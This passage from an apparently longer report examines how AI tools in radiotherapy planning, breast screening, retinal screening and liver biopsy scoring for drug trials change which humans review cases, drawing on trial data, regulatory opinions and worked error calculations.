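In Aberdeen a rule sent cases to the senior readers, but in many other parts of medicine a junior doctor has to decide to ask for help, and AI can affect that decision. *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that helps plan radiotherapy for chest tumours. Before treatment, a specialist outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, so that the beam hits the tumour and spares the organs. Seventeen specialists in Bangladesh outlined scans from 305 patients, once by hand and once by editing the program's outlines, at least four weeks apart.

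| | Juniors (under 10 years) | Seniors (10–15 years) | Experts (20 years or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted a colleague, without AI | 51.6% | 19.1% | 4.6% |
| Consulted a colleague, with AI | 13.5% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Overlap with reference outlines, without AI | 0.861 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Overlap with reference outlines, with AI | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.970 |

Overlap here is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. A panel of three specialists drew the reference outlines.

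The juniors' work clearly improved with the program. They did better than seniors working by hand, so they had good reason to ask for help less often, and their average confidence score rose from 0.57 to 0.84. But the program's unedited outlines scored 0.923. The juniors edited about 70% of them, yet on average this barely changed the score, whereas the experts' edits raised it to 0.970.

For every 100 cases a junior doctor handles, about 38 that would once have prompted a consultation no longer do. The senior doctor keeps the formal authority to correct any of them but hears about fewer. The consultation rates can't show whether juniors stopped asking about easy cases or about cases in which the program was wrong but convincing. The second kind is dangerous because neither the junior nor the program gives the senior a reason to look.

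A department could reduce this risk by making some referrals automatic. The program in Bangladesh estimates the uncertainty of each outline, and the most uncertain cases could go straight to an expert whether or not the junior feels sure. That would miss errors in outlines it rated as low in uncertainty, so it would make sense to refer a random sample of the other cases too. Aberdeen's rule similarly didn't require any reader to admit to being unsure before a senior colleague looked at the case.

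### Who counts as senior

Designs like Aberdeen's assume that a service can identify good reviewers. Until August 2016, only doctors in England could arbitrate alone or lead a panel. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) announced that suitably experienced radiographers could also do this, partly to reduce delays caused by staff shortages. Under current NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance, the director of each service approves its arbiters and reviews their results every year. The guidance calls it "helpful" for an experienced person to lead a panel that includes inexperienced readers. But Hackney, in *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, notes that nobody has specified how sensitive and specific the third reader should be. Years of experience and numbers of cases are used instead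 of measured accuracy.

Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* quotes the Derby radiologists' warning that AI would create many more arbitrations and could lead to unnecessary recalls, "particularly when arbitration/consensus is led by less experienced screen readers". The recall figures support this concern. Derby's human readers recalled about 305 women. If the reviewers had recalled AI-flagged women at the Aberdeen rate, they would have added about 46, and at the German rate nearly 200, an increase of almost two thirds.

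However, the German meetings included a programme director, so a senior person's presence doesn't guarantee restraint. None of these studies tested the effect of seniority directly by giving junior and senior arbiters the same AI flags. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that less experienced readers would accept more false marks, so the concern is plausible.

A senior reviewer also doesn't have to make the final decision. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes an American version in which one radiologist reads each mammogram with AI support. If the radiologist clears a mammogram that the AI rates as highly suspicious, a breast specialist chosen for experience and past performance reviews it. If the specialist agrees with the AI, the specialist discusses the case with the original radiologist, who makes the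 final decision. Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations.

The American arrangement lets the original radiologist explain an earlier biopsy or an unchanged spot, but it also lets the person who may have missed the cancer reject the expert's advice. After the arrangement was introduced, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. The study compared two periods and could not separate the effect of the expert review from that of the AI support during the first reading. Most of its authors work for the company that makes the software.

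All these designs need more time from the people who are hardest to replace. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the tool in the British EDITH trial will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. Unlike Aberdeen's live review, EDITH tests AI as a replacement for one of the two human readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Services that keep both readers could at least use the extra reviews for teaching. Ng and colleagues suggest training mammogram readers on the flagged cases because they are probably harder than average. The reviews in Aberdeen took about half a minute each.

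## When AI decides how many people look at a case

In Aberdeen's live workflow, AI could only add human review. Services that are short of readers would rather cut some human readings, so in several designs the software's output determines whether a mammogram gets two human readers, one or none. People have fewer chances to catch the software's mistakes as it decides more.

### Tags and warnings in Germany

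The German study PRAIM left the most decisions to people. At 12 screening sites, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference of both readers and at least one head radiologist decided whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023.

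The program, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had decided. If the radiologist called one of these normal, the program marked the suspicious area and showed a warning, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning.

For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the program, and 3,959 of these women had scores high enough for a warning. In 1,726 of these cases no warning appeared, presumably because the radiologist had already flagged the examination. Radiologists saw a warning in the other 2,233 cases and accepted it in 1,077 (48%). This led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the women had cancer.

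About 24% of the warnings therefore ended in a recall, whereas ScreenTrustCAD's panels recalled fewer than 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Different thresholds for flagging probably explain much of the gap. The Stockholm program flagged 5.5% of examinations, more than three times the German share, and only one in 99 of the flags raised by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 11 warnings in Germany. The groups aren't quite alike, though, because the other German radiologist may already have flagged the woman. For the same reason, Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise" is too strong.

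Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings. How many of those women had cancer will only become clear from two to three years of follow-up.

Overall, the study estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls hardly changed (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without). These estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the case. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the program, and some used it for mammograms tagged normal but switched to their old software for the rest. Before the correction, the figures per 1,000 were 6.4 cancers with AI and 6.0 without, and 44.5 recalls with AI and 38.4 without. The correction held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. More than half of the extra cancers were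 still confined to the milk ducts. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara.

The "normal" tags may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. Where neither radiologist used the program, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that it had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36. The difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.05), or radiologists may have moved worrying cases to the old software. It is also consistent with automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning, though tagged images are probably easier to read.

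Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging false alarms. The raw counts show no sign of this, since radiologists recalled 1.2% of tagged women in the AI group and 1.1% in the other group.

The paper also models what would happen if nobody read the examinations that AI tagged "normal". Readings would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading. Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, 20 would go undetected. That figure includes only the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If they would have found 36 without it, the true loss is closer to 36.

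### One radiologist or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI went further and removed the second reader for most women. It is also the strongest test of sorting by AI, because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists.

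About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which fits the trial's reported 44% reduction in readings.

The final results came out in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. Each group had about 53,000 women. The table combines figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, with detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and total interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

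| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| – invasive | 75 | 89 |
| – large | 38 | 48 |
| – of a more aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard. Removing the second reader for nine women in ten therefore probably did little or no harm, but the trial doesn't show that the new arrangement prevents interval cancers. Recalls hardly changed. Among the first 80,033 women, Sánchez reports that radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and that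 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen or later, or would never have caused harm. Yet finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

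The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets this pattern as suggesting real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems more likely than not, although some small invasive tumours also grow very slowly.

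In the MASAI trial, fewer readers found more cancers. The trial removed most second readings and also gave the remaining readers the program's marks, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. Two radiologists with the same marks might have found even more cancers, and one radiologist without them might have found fewer.

The MASAI trial also doesn't remove the concern from the eye-tracking experiment, in which readers missed more cancers when the software had left them unmarked. When a cancer received a low score in MASAI, only one person read the mammogram, and the lack of marks may also have reassured that reader. The interval cancer figures suggest that gains elsewhere at least made up for any cancers missed this way.

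### When agreement closes the case

In MASAI, the program determined how many people read each case, but its own assessment did not count as a reading. In "supporting reader" designs, the program's assessment counts as the second reading if it matches the first reader's, so a second person reads only the cases where the two differ.

*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* simulated this with 280,594 past examinations from seven sites in two countries. The program agreed with the first reader in 245,395 cases (87%), which left 35,199 for a second person to read. After the second reading, 5,056 examinations needed arbitration. If the AI had been used as an ordinary independent reader, all 35,199 disagreements would have gone to arbitration.

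These counts imply that the second reader sided with the first reader against the program in about six out of seven disagreements. The second readers had read an ordinary mix of mammograms without knowing which were in dispute. In a real supporting-reader service, they would see only disputed cases, and the paper calls for research on how that would affect them. They might look harder, or get used to overruling the program.

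GEMINI tested two versions of the idea using the Aberdeen mammograms. In the version that *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* calls "triage", the program replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's, whether that was to recall the woman or not. With the strictest of the four thresholds, this cut human readings by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, and missed one cancer that ordinary double reading had found. In "triage negatives", the program replaced the second reader only when both it and the first reader classed the images as normal. At a more sensitive threshold, this cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and missed none of the 106 cancers that ordinary screening had found.

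Recalls fell because removing second readings also removed many suspicions that had ended in false alarms. None of the 106 cancers were lost, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true loss of nearly 3%. The simulation also can't count cancers that everyone missed. Adding the live senior review to triage negatives, using the review's strictest threshold, would have raised detection by up to 9.4% while still reducing recalls and saving at least a third of readings.

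### Errors that a person and a program share

Agreement between the program and the human reader is the critical point in these designs because nobody looks for mistakes after it. An arbitrator can correct the program when it misses a cancer that the reader spots, but if both miss it, the arbitrator never sees the case.

How often a reader and a program both miss a cancer depends on how accurate each is and on whether they tend to miss the same cancers. For example, suppose each misses 200 cancers among the same 1,000 women with cancer. If their errors are independent, the program misses a fifth of the reader's 200, so both miss 40. If the same cancers tend to be hard for both, the program might miss half of the reader's 200, so both would miss 100.

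| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the cancer | 640 | 700 |
| Only one flags it, so another person looks | 320 | 200 |
| Both miss it and the case closes | 40 | 100 |

In both columns, the reader and the program each have a sensitivity of 80%. But even if every later decision were perfect, the workflow would find only 96% of the cancers in the first column and 90% in the second. If the reader and the program each miss a share *m* of cancers, both miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *m* at 0.2, this is 0.04 when *ρ* is zero and 0.10 when *ρ* is 0.375.

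Correlated errors also make the workflow look better from day to day, because there are fewer disagreements to resolve. A service that monitored only its arbitration rate could easily mistake these shared errors for good performance. To detect them, it would have to ask a second person to review a random sample of the cases that the AI and the first reader both called normal, or wait for interval cancers to appear.

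*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides real data from another field. Three retina specialists in Seoul each labelled 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye for three diseases. The researchers then combined the specialists' labels with those of a commercial program. If the program and one specialist agreed, their shared label was the result. If they disagreed, a second specialist's label decided it. No specialist had seen any other answer, so the outcome was a majority vote.

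This roughly halved the number of human readings, from 2.00–2.10 per photograph to 1.02–1.11. For diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, accuracy was about the same as with human double reading. But the vote corrected the program's false alarms far more reliably than its misses. The ranges in the table cover different pairs of specialists.

| Disease | False alarms corrected | Misses corrected |
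|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
| Blocked retinal vein | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

Both specialists had to disagree with the program to correct either kind of error. They rarely saw disease in healthy eyes, so they nearly always corrected false alarms. They corrected far fewer misses, apparently because the program tended to miss cases that people also found hard. For diabetic retinopathy, each specialist called between 7.0% and 7.6% of the photographs positive, and 7.8% really were. If few of these calls were false alarms, each specialist caught roughly nine in ten cases, and any two must both have caught about 80% or more. Two specialists should then have corrected about 30 of the program's 37 misses if those were typical cases, but they corrected 17 to 20.

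The choice of specialists mattered too. For macular degeneration, one specialist was much more willing than the others to call a photograph positive. Combinations of the program and two specialists had sensitivities of 92% and 95% when they included this person, and 84% when they did not. The three specialists without AI had a sensitivity of 84.5%. Baek and colleagues think that more conservative readers overturned many of the program's correct detections, much as the London arbiters did. The results may favour the human readers because the specialists' own labels helped to establish the correct answers. Two of the study's four authors work for the program's maker.

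Human readers and AI are also likely to make some of the same errors in mammography. Some cancers are invisible or barely visible on the image. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reviews earlier studies in which 17% to 58% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight on the previous mammogram. Neither a person nor a program could have found most of the others. Programs also learn partly from people. The developers of the PRAIM software trained it on radiologists' reports and outlines as well as biopsy results.

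Showing readers the AI output adds another source of shared errors. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulated five workflows with Australian data. Automation bias improved results when one person read each case and worsened them when several did. This is likely because a single reader gains from deferring to a good program, whereas several readers who defer to it lose their independence from one another.

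Two people also share errors, so replacing a colleague with AI makes things worse only if the AI's misses resemble the first reader's more closely than the colleague's did. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, which suggests otherwise. A more sensitive threshold also reduces shared misses but lowers specificity. In the retinal study, aiming for a sensitivity of 99.5% instead of 95% raised the workflow's sensitivity for macular degeneration from 85% to 94% with one pair of specialists, while specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%.

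### AI alone when it is confident

Hybrid reading removes people altogether from some cases. In a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, the program estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, a case with a low probability of cancer counted as normal, and a woman with a high probability counted as recalled. Two radiologists read all the other cases.

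The uncertainty measure that worked best was based on entropy. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. It measures how decisive the program's estimate is, not whether the estimate is right. If the program detects no sign of a faint tumour and puts the probability of one near 0%, entropy will be low even though the estimate is wrong.

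AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a dataset of 41,469 mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, with detection and recall similar to those of double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have dismissed on its own, in a 52-year-old woman whom the real screening programme had recalled after arbitration.

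One loss in 332 is impressive, but the data contain few interval cancers, which are the most likely to reveal a confident mistake. There were 34, or 0.8 per 1,000 examinations, while Gommers's figures for the current Dutch programme imply about 2.5 per 1,000.

The study was also a simulation using old images. Verboom told RSNA that some women might one day go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but "we're not there yet". *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a review of 31 studies, reports that sorting designs cut readings by 40% to 90%, but calls for long-term population studies before AI reads alone.

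### Who can still change the outcome

The four questions about effective authority have quite different answers in these designs. The last column covers only the 38% of cases that the program would handle alone.

| | PRAIM | MASAI | Supporting reader | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person examine the case before it closes? | Yes, two people | Yes, but only one for about 90% | Yes, but only one for up to 87% | No |
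| Did that person form a view before seeing the AI output? | Before any warning, but not before a "normal" tag | Not necessarily, because the images carry marks | Yes, if the service hides the output | Nobody forms a view |
| Could that person realistically decide otherwise? | Yes, and radiologists rejected 52% of warnings | Yes, but usually without a colleague to notice a miss | Yes, by disagreeing with the program, which brings in a second person | No |
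| What happens if nobody acts? | The radiologist's first decision stands | A low score leaves the case with one reader | Agreement stands | The program's decision stands |

PRAIM's warnings rate best because the radiologist decides first, sees a warning only when the AI's assessment differs, and must respond to it. The "normal" tag in the same software is weaker on the second question because the radiologist sees it before opening the images.

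MASAI and the supporting-reader design use similar numbers of readers but apply the software at different times. In MASAI, the score determines the number of readers before anyone has looked at the images. If the single reader passes a low-scoring mammogram, nobody else reviews it. In the supporting-reader design, the software compares its result with a decision the reader has already made, and can send the case to a second person if the reader has missed something. This gives the first reader less power over the outcome but makes them less likely to be the only safeguard.

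In hybrid reading, if the program confidently recalls a healthy woman, doctors at the clinic will examine her and can correct the mistake, though she will have had some worry and an unnecessary visit. If it confidently passes a woman with cancer, nobody can correct the mistake until she has symptoms or comes to her next screen.

### Where screening programmes already do this

In Sweden, the change is happening region by region. Lund University quotes Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, as saying that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening and that more should follow. This isn't a national move to one reader plus AI. Capio Sankt Göran in Stockholm uses AI as an independent reader alongside one radiologist, whereas the MASAI design keeps two radiologists for the highest scores. Sweden's rules may become more uniform. In September 2026 the government asked its health and welfare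 board to propose how the state could take more responsibility for cancer screening and reduce disparities (Regeringskansliet, *Socialstyrelsen ska se över statens ansvar för cancerscreening*, 2026).

Denmark's experience is also regional. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* attributes it to the national programme, but the GEMINI paper places routine AI use in the Capital Region, around Copenhagen. After AI was introduced, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, recalls fell by 20.5%, and the proportion of recalled women who had cancer rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Readings fell by 33.5%. If the whole saving came from removing second readers, about two thirds of mammograms now have only one reader. The improvements are large, but, as at Capio Sankt Göran, they come from comparing the periods before and after AI was introduced.

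Other services are still deciding whether to use AI. Ireland's Health Service Executive is "exploring" it because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Software that reads mammograms won't replace the radiographers who take them, though it could free up time for any who also read them.

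### Britain's EDITH trial

In November 2026, Britain began recruiting for EDITH, a much larger test. Over three years, the trial will invite nearly 700,000 women aged 50 to 71 who attend routine screening, starting at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites. Faisal (2026) writes in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial* that the women will take part unless they opt out. The New Statesman puts the cost at £11 million, which the National Institute for Health and Care Research is paying.

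With AI as the second reader, a person would still look at every mammogram, but for most women only one person would. As in the London arbitration study, the difficult part is what happens when the specialist and the AI disagree. If both miss a cancer, the error will go unnoticed at first, as in any design where a case is closed when the readers agree.

EDITH's size should help with that. MASAI had only 175 interval cancers, too few to distinguish a useful reduction from a modest increase. EDITH would have about 1,300 at the English rate of 19 per 10,000 women over three years. If half of the women had AI-supported reading, that would be enough to estimate the difference in interval cancer rates between the two groups to within about 11%.

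The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment to the trial, despite its warning about the immediate shortage of radiologists. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, argues that the MASAI results could justify using AI to take over some of radiologists' reading, freeing them for other clinical work and perhaps shortening waiting times. Both views can be right, because the trial will take years and so can't help with current vacancies.

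EDITH's interval cancer results will not be complete until around the end of 2032 if recruitment lasts three years and follow-up another three. By then, services may be using quite different software. Vara's program, for example, went through ten updates during the 20 months of PRAIM.

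## Liver biopsies in drug trials: one pathologist with AI in place of a panel

Breast screening programmes are still testing whether AI can replace one of two readers. In trials of drugs for the liver disease MASH, the European regulator has already accepted an AI program and one pathologist in place of a panel of three. The US regulator has qualified the same program. MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, until recently called NASH) is a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. Pathologists read liver biopsies to decide who can join a trial and who has improved, and those readings determine whether the drug counts as effective.

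### Why a single point matters

Pathologists score four features of each biopsy: fat (0 to 3); inflammation (0 to 3); ballooning, or swollen and damaged liver cells (0 to 2); and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). Many trials admit only patients who score at least four points in total on the first three features, with at least one on each, and have a certain amount of scarring. After treatment, pathologists score a second biopsy. MASH counts as resolved if ballooning is 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1. The other usual measure of success is a fall of at least one stage in scarring. A one-point difference on one feature can therefore change whether a patient's treatment counts as a success.

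Pathologists scoring the same biopsy often differ by a point. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study of 678 biopsies in which pairs of readers gave the same scarring stage only 51% of the time. Other studies found better agreement, and EMA treats this one as close to a worst case.

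Most of the evidence uses weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It equals 1 − *D*/*E*, where *D* is the average distance in points between two sets of scores and *E* is the average distance expected from pairing the scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scarring, published kappas between pathologists range from 0.48 to 0.84. For inflammation they are mostly below 0.5, and pathologists who score the same slides twice don't agree very well with their own first scores either.

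In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2025), Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues argue that this noise can hide a drug's real effect, especially in small trials. Sponsors can compensate by enrolling more patients or paying for more readings. In one widely used arrangement, two pathologists score every biopsy and a third settles their disagreements, much like double reading with arbitration in breast screening.

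### How AIM-NASH arrives at a score

The program, AIM-NASH (now also called AIM-MASH), comes from the Boston company PathAI. It first classifies each pixel of a scanned slide, for instance as fat or scar tissue. PathAI trained this part on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second part, trained on slides that ten liver pathologists had scored, converts the pattern of classified pixels into the four scores.

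Those ten pathologists disagreed with one another, so PathAI modelled each one's score as a shared estimate plus a personal bias. When the program scores a new slide, it reports only the shared estimate, which is roughly the average score the ten would give. This gives it some of the advantages of a panel, but the averaging happened during training, so a new slide doesn't get ten separate readings.

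### What the two regulators allow

EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion in February 2025. Sponsors may use the program in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, both to select patients and to measure results, as "an aid to a single central pathologist". The pathologist must confirm that the sample is good enough, look for signs of other disease, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The opinion covers only the version that PathAI submitted and slides from one scanner model. It does not cover using the program to judge progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final endpoint.

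The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in December 2025. Its announcement makes pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation" and has them review the whole slide and the program's output before accepting or rejecting its scores (FDA, 2025). According to PathAI (2025), drug companies can now use the program within these limits without resubmitting the evidence behind it. Neither decision covers diagnosis in ordinary patient care, which has its own rules.

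The regulators' reasons are practical. FDA points out that independent readings by several experts take time and produce variable scores, and it expects the program to make scoring more uniform and save resources. EMA writes that the program and one pathologist will replace a panel of three. It also calls the program a supplement to the pathologist's review and "not a substitute", which is true of the one pathologist who remains.

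### A pathologist who can't change a score by one point

In the workflow EMA describes, the pathologist can reject the program's score only if their own assessment differs from it by two points or more. If the difference is smaller, the pathologist records agreement and the program's score stands. A rejected score goes to a second pathologist. If the second agrees with the first, their score is final, and otherwise the two confer. If they still disagree, the first pathologist decides, though individual trials may set their own procedures after a rejection.

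This rule makes sense because letting every pathologist move scores by a point would bring back the variability that the program is meant to remove. But a one-point difference also determines whether a patient has improved.

The problem is clearest for ballooning, which is scored from 0 to 2. If the program gives a 1 and the pathologist sees no ballooned cells, the patient's MASH may have resolved, but the pathologist can't reject the score as wrong because no score on the scale is two points away from 1. The pathologist can reject the slide only for other reasons, such as poor quality or signs of another disease. In one of PathAI's test sets, the program gave a 1 to 58 of 145 slides.

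In the main validation study, pathologists differed from the program by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. Two-point differences ranged from 0.27% of cases for fat to 1.83% for scarring. For every scarring score that pathologists could send to a colleague, they had to let stand at least eight that they disagreed with.

Even 15% to 22% may understate independent disagreement, because the pathologists saw the program's scores as they assessed the slides. Pairs of pathologists working without the program disagreed on 30% of fat scores and 55% of inflammation scores. The program may score more like each pathologist than most colleagues do, or seeing the program's scores may have influenced the pathologists, as AI estimates did in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment on tumour-cell counts.

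### Agreement with expert consensus

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Five experts, working as two panels, supplied the reference scores. Two members of a panel scored each biopsy, and a third broke ties. Eight other pathologists worked without AI, and at least three of them scored each biopsy. Six used the program, and each biopsy received one final assisted score.

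The table shows weighted kappas for agreement with the reference scores. The last column uses the median of several unassisted pathologists' scores to represent a second panel. That comparison used a slightly different reference, the median of the expert panel's scores, but this hardly changed the kappas for pathologists with AI.

| Feature | One pathologist without AI | AI alone | One pathologist with AI | Second panel without AI |
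|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The pathologist's review barely changed accuracy by this measure. The largest change was for scarring, the feature with the most two-point disagreements, where accuracy went from 0.636 to 0.653.

The study formally tested whether a pathologist with AI would be at most 0.1 worse than individual pathologists without it. Pathologists with AI met this standard on all four features and were clearly better on inflammation and ballooning. They also did better on the combined judgement of whether MASH had resolved, where kappa rose from 0.37 without AI to 0.53 with it.

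But the program is replacing a panel, so the last column is the more relevant comparison. EMA raised this objection, and PathAI supplied the extra analysis in response. That analysis supports the company's claim that the program is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists" for inflammation and ballooning, but not for fat or scarring, where the second panel agreed with the experts more than the program did. Pulaski and colleagues report that the program was non-inferior on all four features, but for scarring the difference was 0.09, just inside the margin of 0.1. The main test required the whole confidence interval to stay inside the margin. The interval for scarring in that test extended about 0.03 either way, and with an interval that wide, a difference of 0.09 would have failed.

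This matters because scarring strongly predicts patients' long-term health. Compared with individual pathologists, pathologists using the program recognised more of the patients whom the experts had placed in scarring stages 2 and 3 (by 9.3 percentage points), but were worse at excluding the others (by 8.6 points). A trial meant for those stages would therefore admit more patients whom an expert panel would have turned away. EMA checked whether this distorted response rates in two past trials and found no important difference, but left open whether the fault is systematic.

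### When the panel's consensus is the standard

In breast screening, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can eventually show whether the panel or the AI was right, but MASH scores have no such check. The panel's consensus is correct by definition, so if the program detects inflammation that the experts missed, the study counts that as an error. Such a study can show that the program matches a panel well, but not that it is better than one.

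When the program makes the same error as the experts, the error counts as a correct answer. This is a particular concern here because the program learned to score from pathologists in PathAI's network, and PathAI chose the panel members partly for their earlier work for the company. If these pathologists share habits, the program may have learned them.

Whether ballooning is found depends heavily on which experts look for it. In a separate study, three specialists looked for ballooned cells in small areas of liver tissue. At least one specialist found them in 118 areas, but all three found them in only 65. One specialist found them in 111 areas and another in 71. A panel with different members would set a different standard, which is why agreement even between two panels had a kappa of only 0.53.

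Using consensus as the standard also makes it easier for the program to beat individual pathologists. Averaging several people's scores removes some of their personal quirks, so the average tends to be closer to another group's consensus than any one person's score is. The table shows this effect without AI. Kappa rose from 0.30 for one pathologist to 0.44 for the median of several on inflammation, and from 0.41 to 0.53 on ballooning. The program's advantage over individuals is about the same size, so much of it may come from the averaging built into its training. The program is still valuable to a sponsor that can't afford a panel.

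Patients' later health offers a way to check the program's scores without relying on a panel. In an earlier study, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 scarring would live without their disease progressing. This is encouraging, but those were finer, continuous scores, and the regulators qualified the ordinary whole-number ones.

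PathAI plans to monitor the program by comparing the program's scores with new consensus scores. If trials stop convening panels, someone will have to convene them to produce those consensus scores.

### What consistency can and can't do

When PathAI ran the program five times on the same images, the scores were identical. When technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, 93% to 96% of scores matched, depending on the feature. Across three sites with different scanners and operators, 85% to 91% matched, and only ballooning clearly exceeded the 85% target. PathAI's advertised "100% repeatable" therefore applies only to rerunning the software on the same images. Still, the program was more consistent than pairs of pathologists, who agreed on only 45% to 70% of scores.

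Pathologists who used the program also agreed almost perfectly with one another. On 79 slides that several of them reviewed, every pair had a kappa of 1 for inflammation, whereas pairs without AI ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. The two-point rule almost guarantees this result, since two pathologists who would have scored a slide one point apart both record the program's score. With AI, their kappa with the experts for inflammation was only 0.42.

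Consistency still matters a lot in a drug trial, because the trial measures change. A program that always rates scarring one stage too high will usually still get the change between two biopsies right. But a pathologist who wavers between stages can record an improvement when the scarring hasn't changed.

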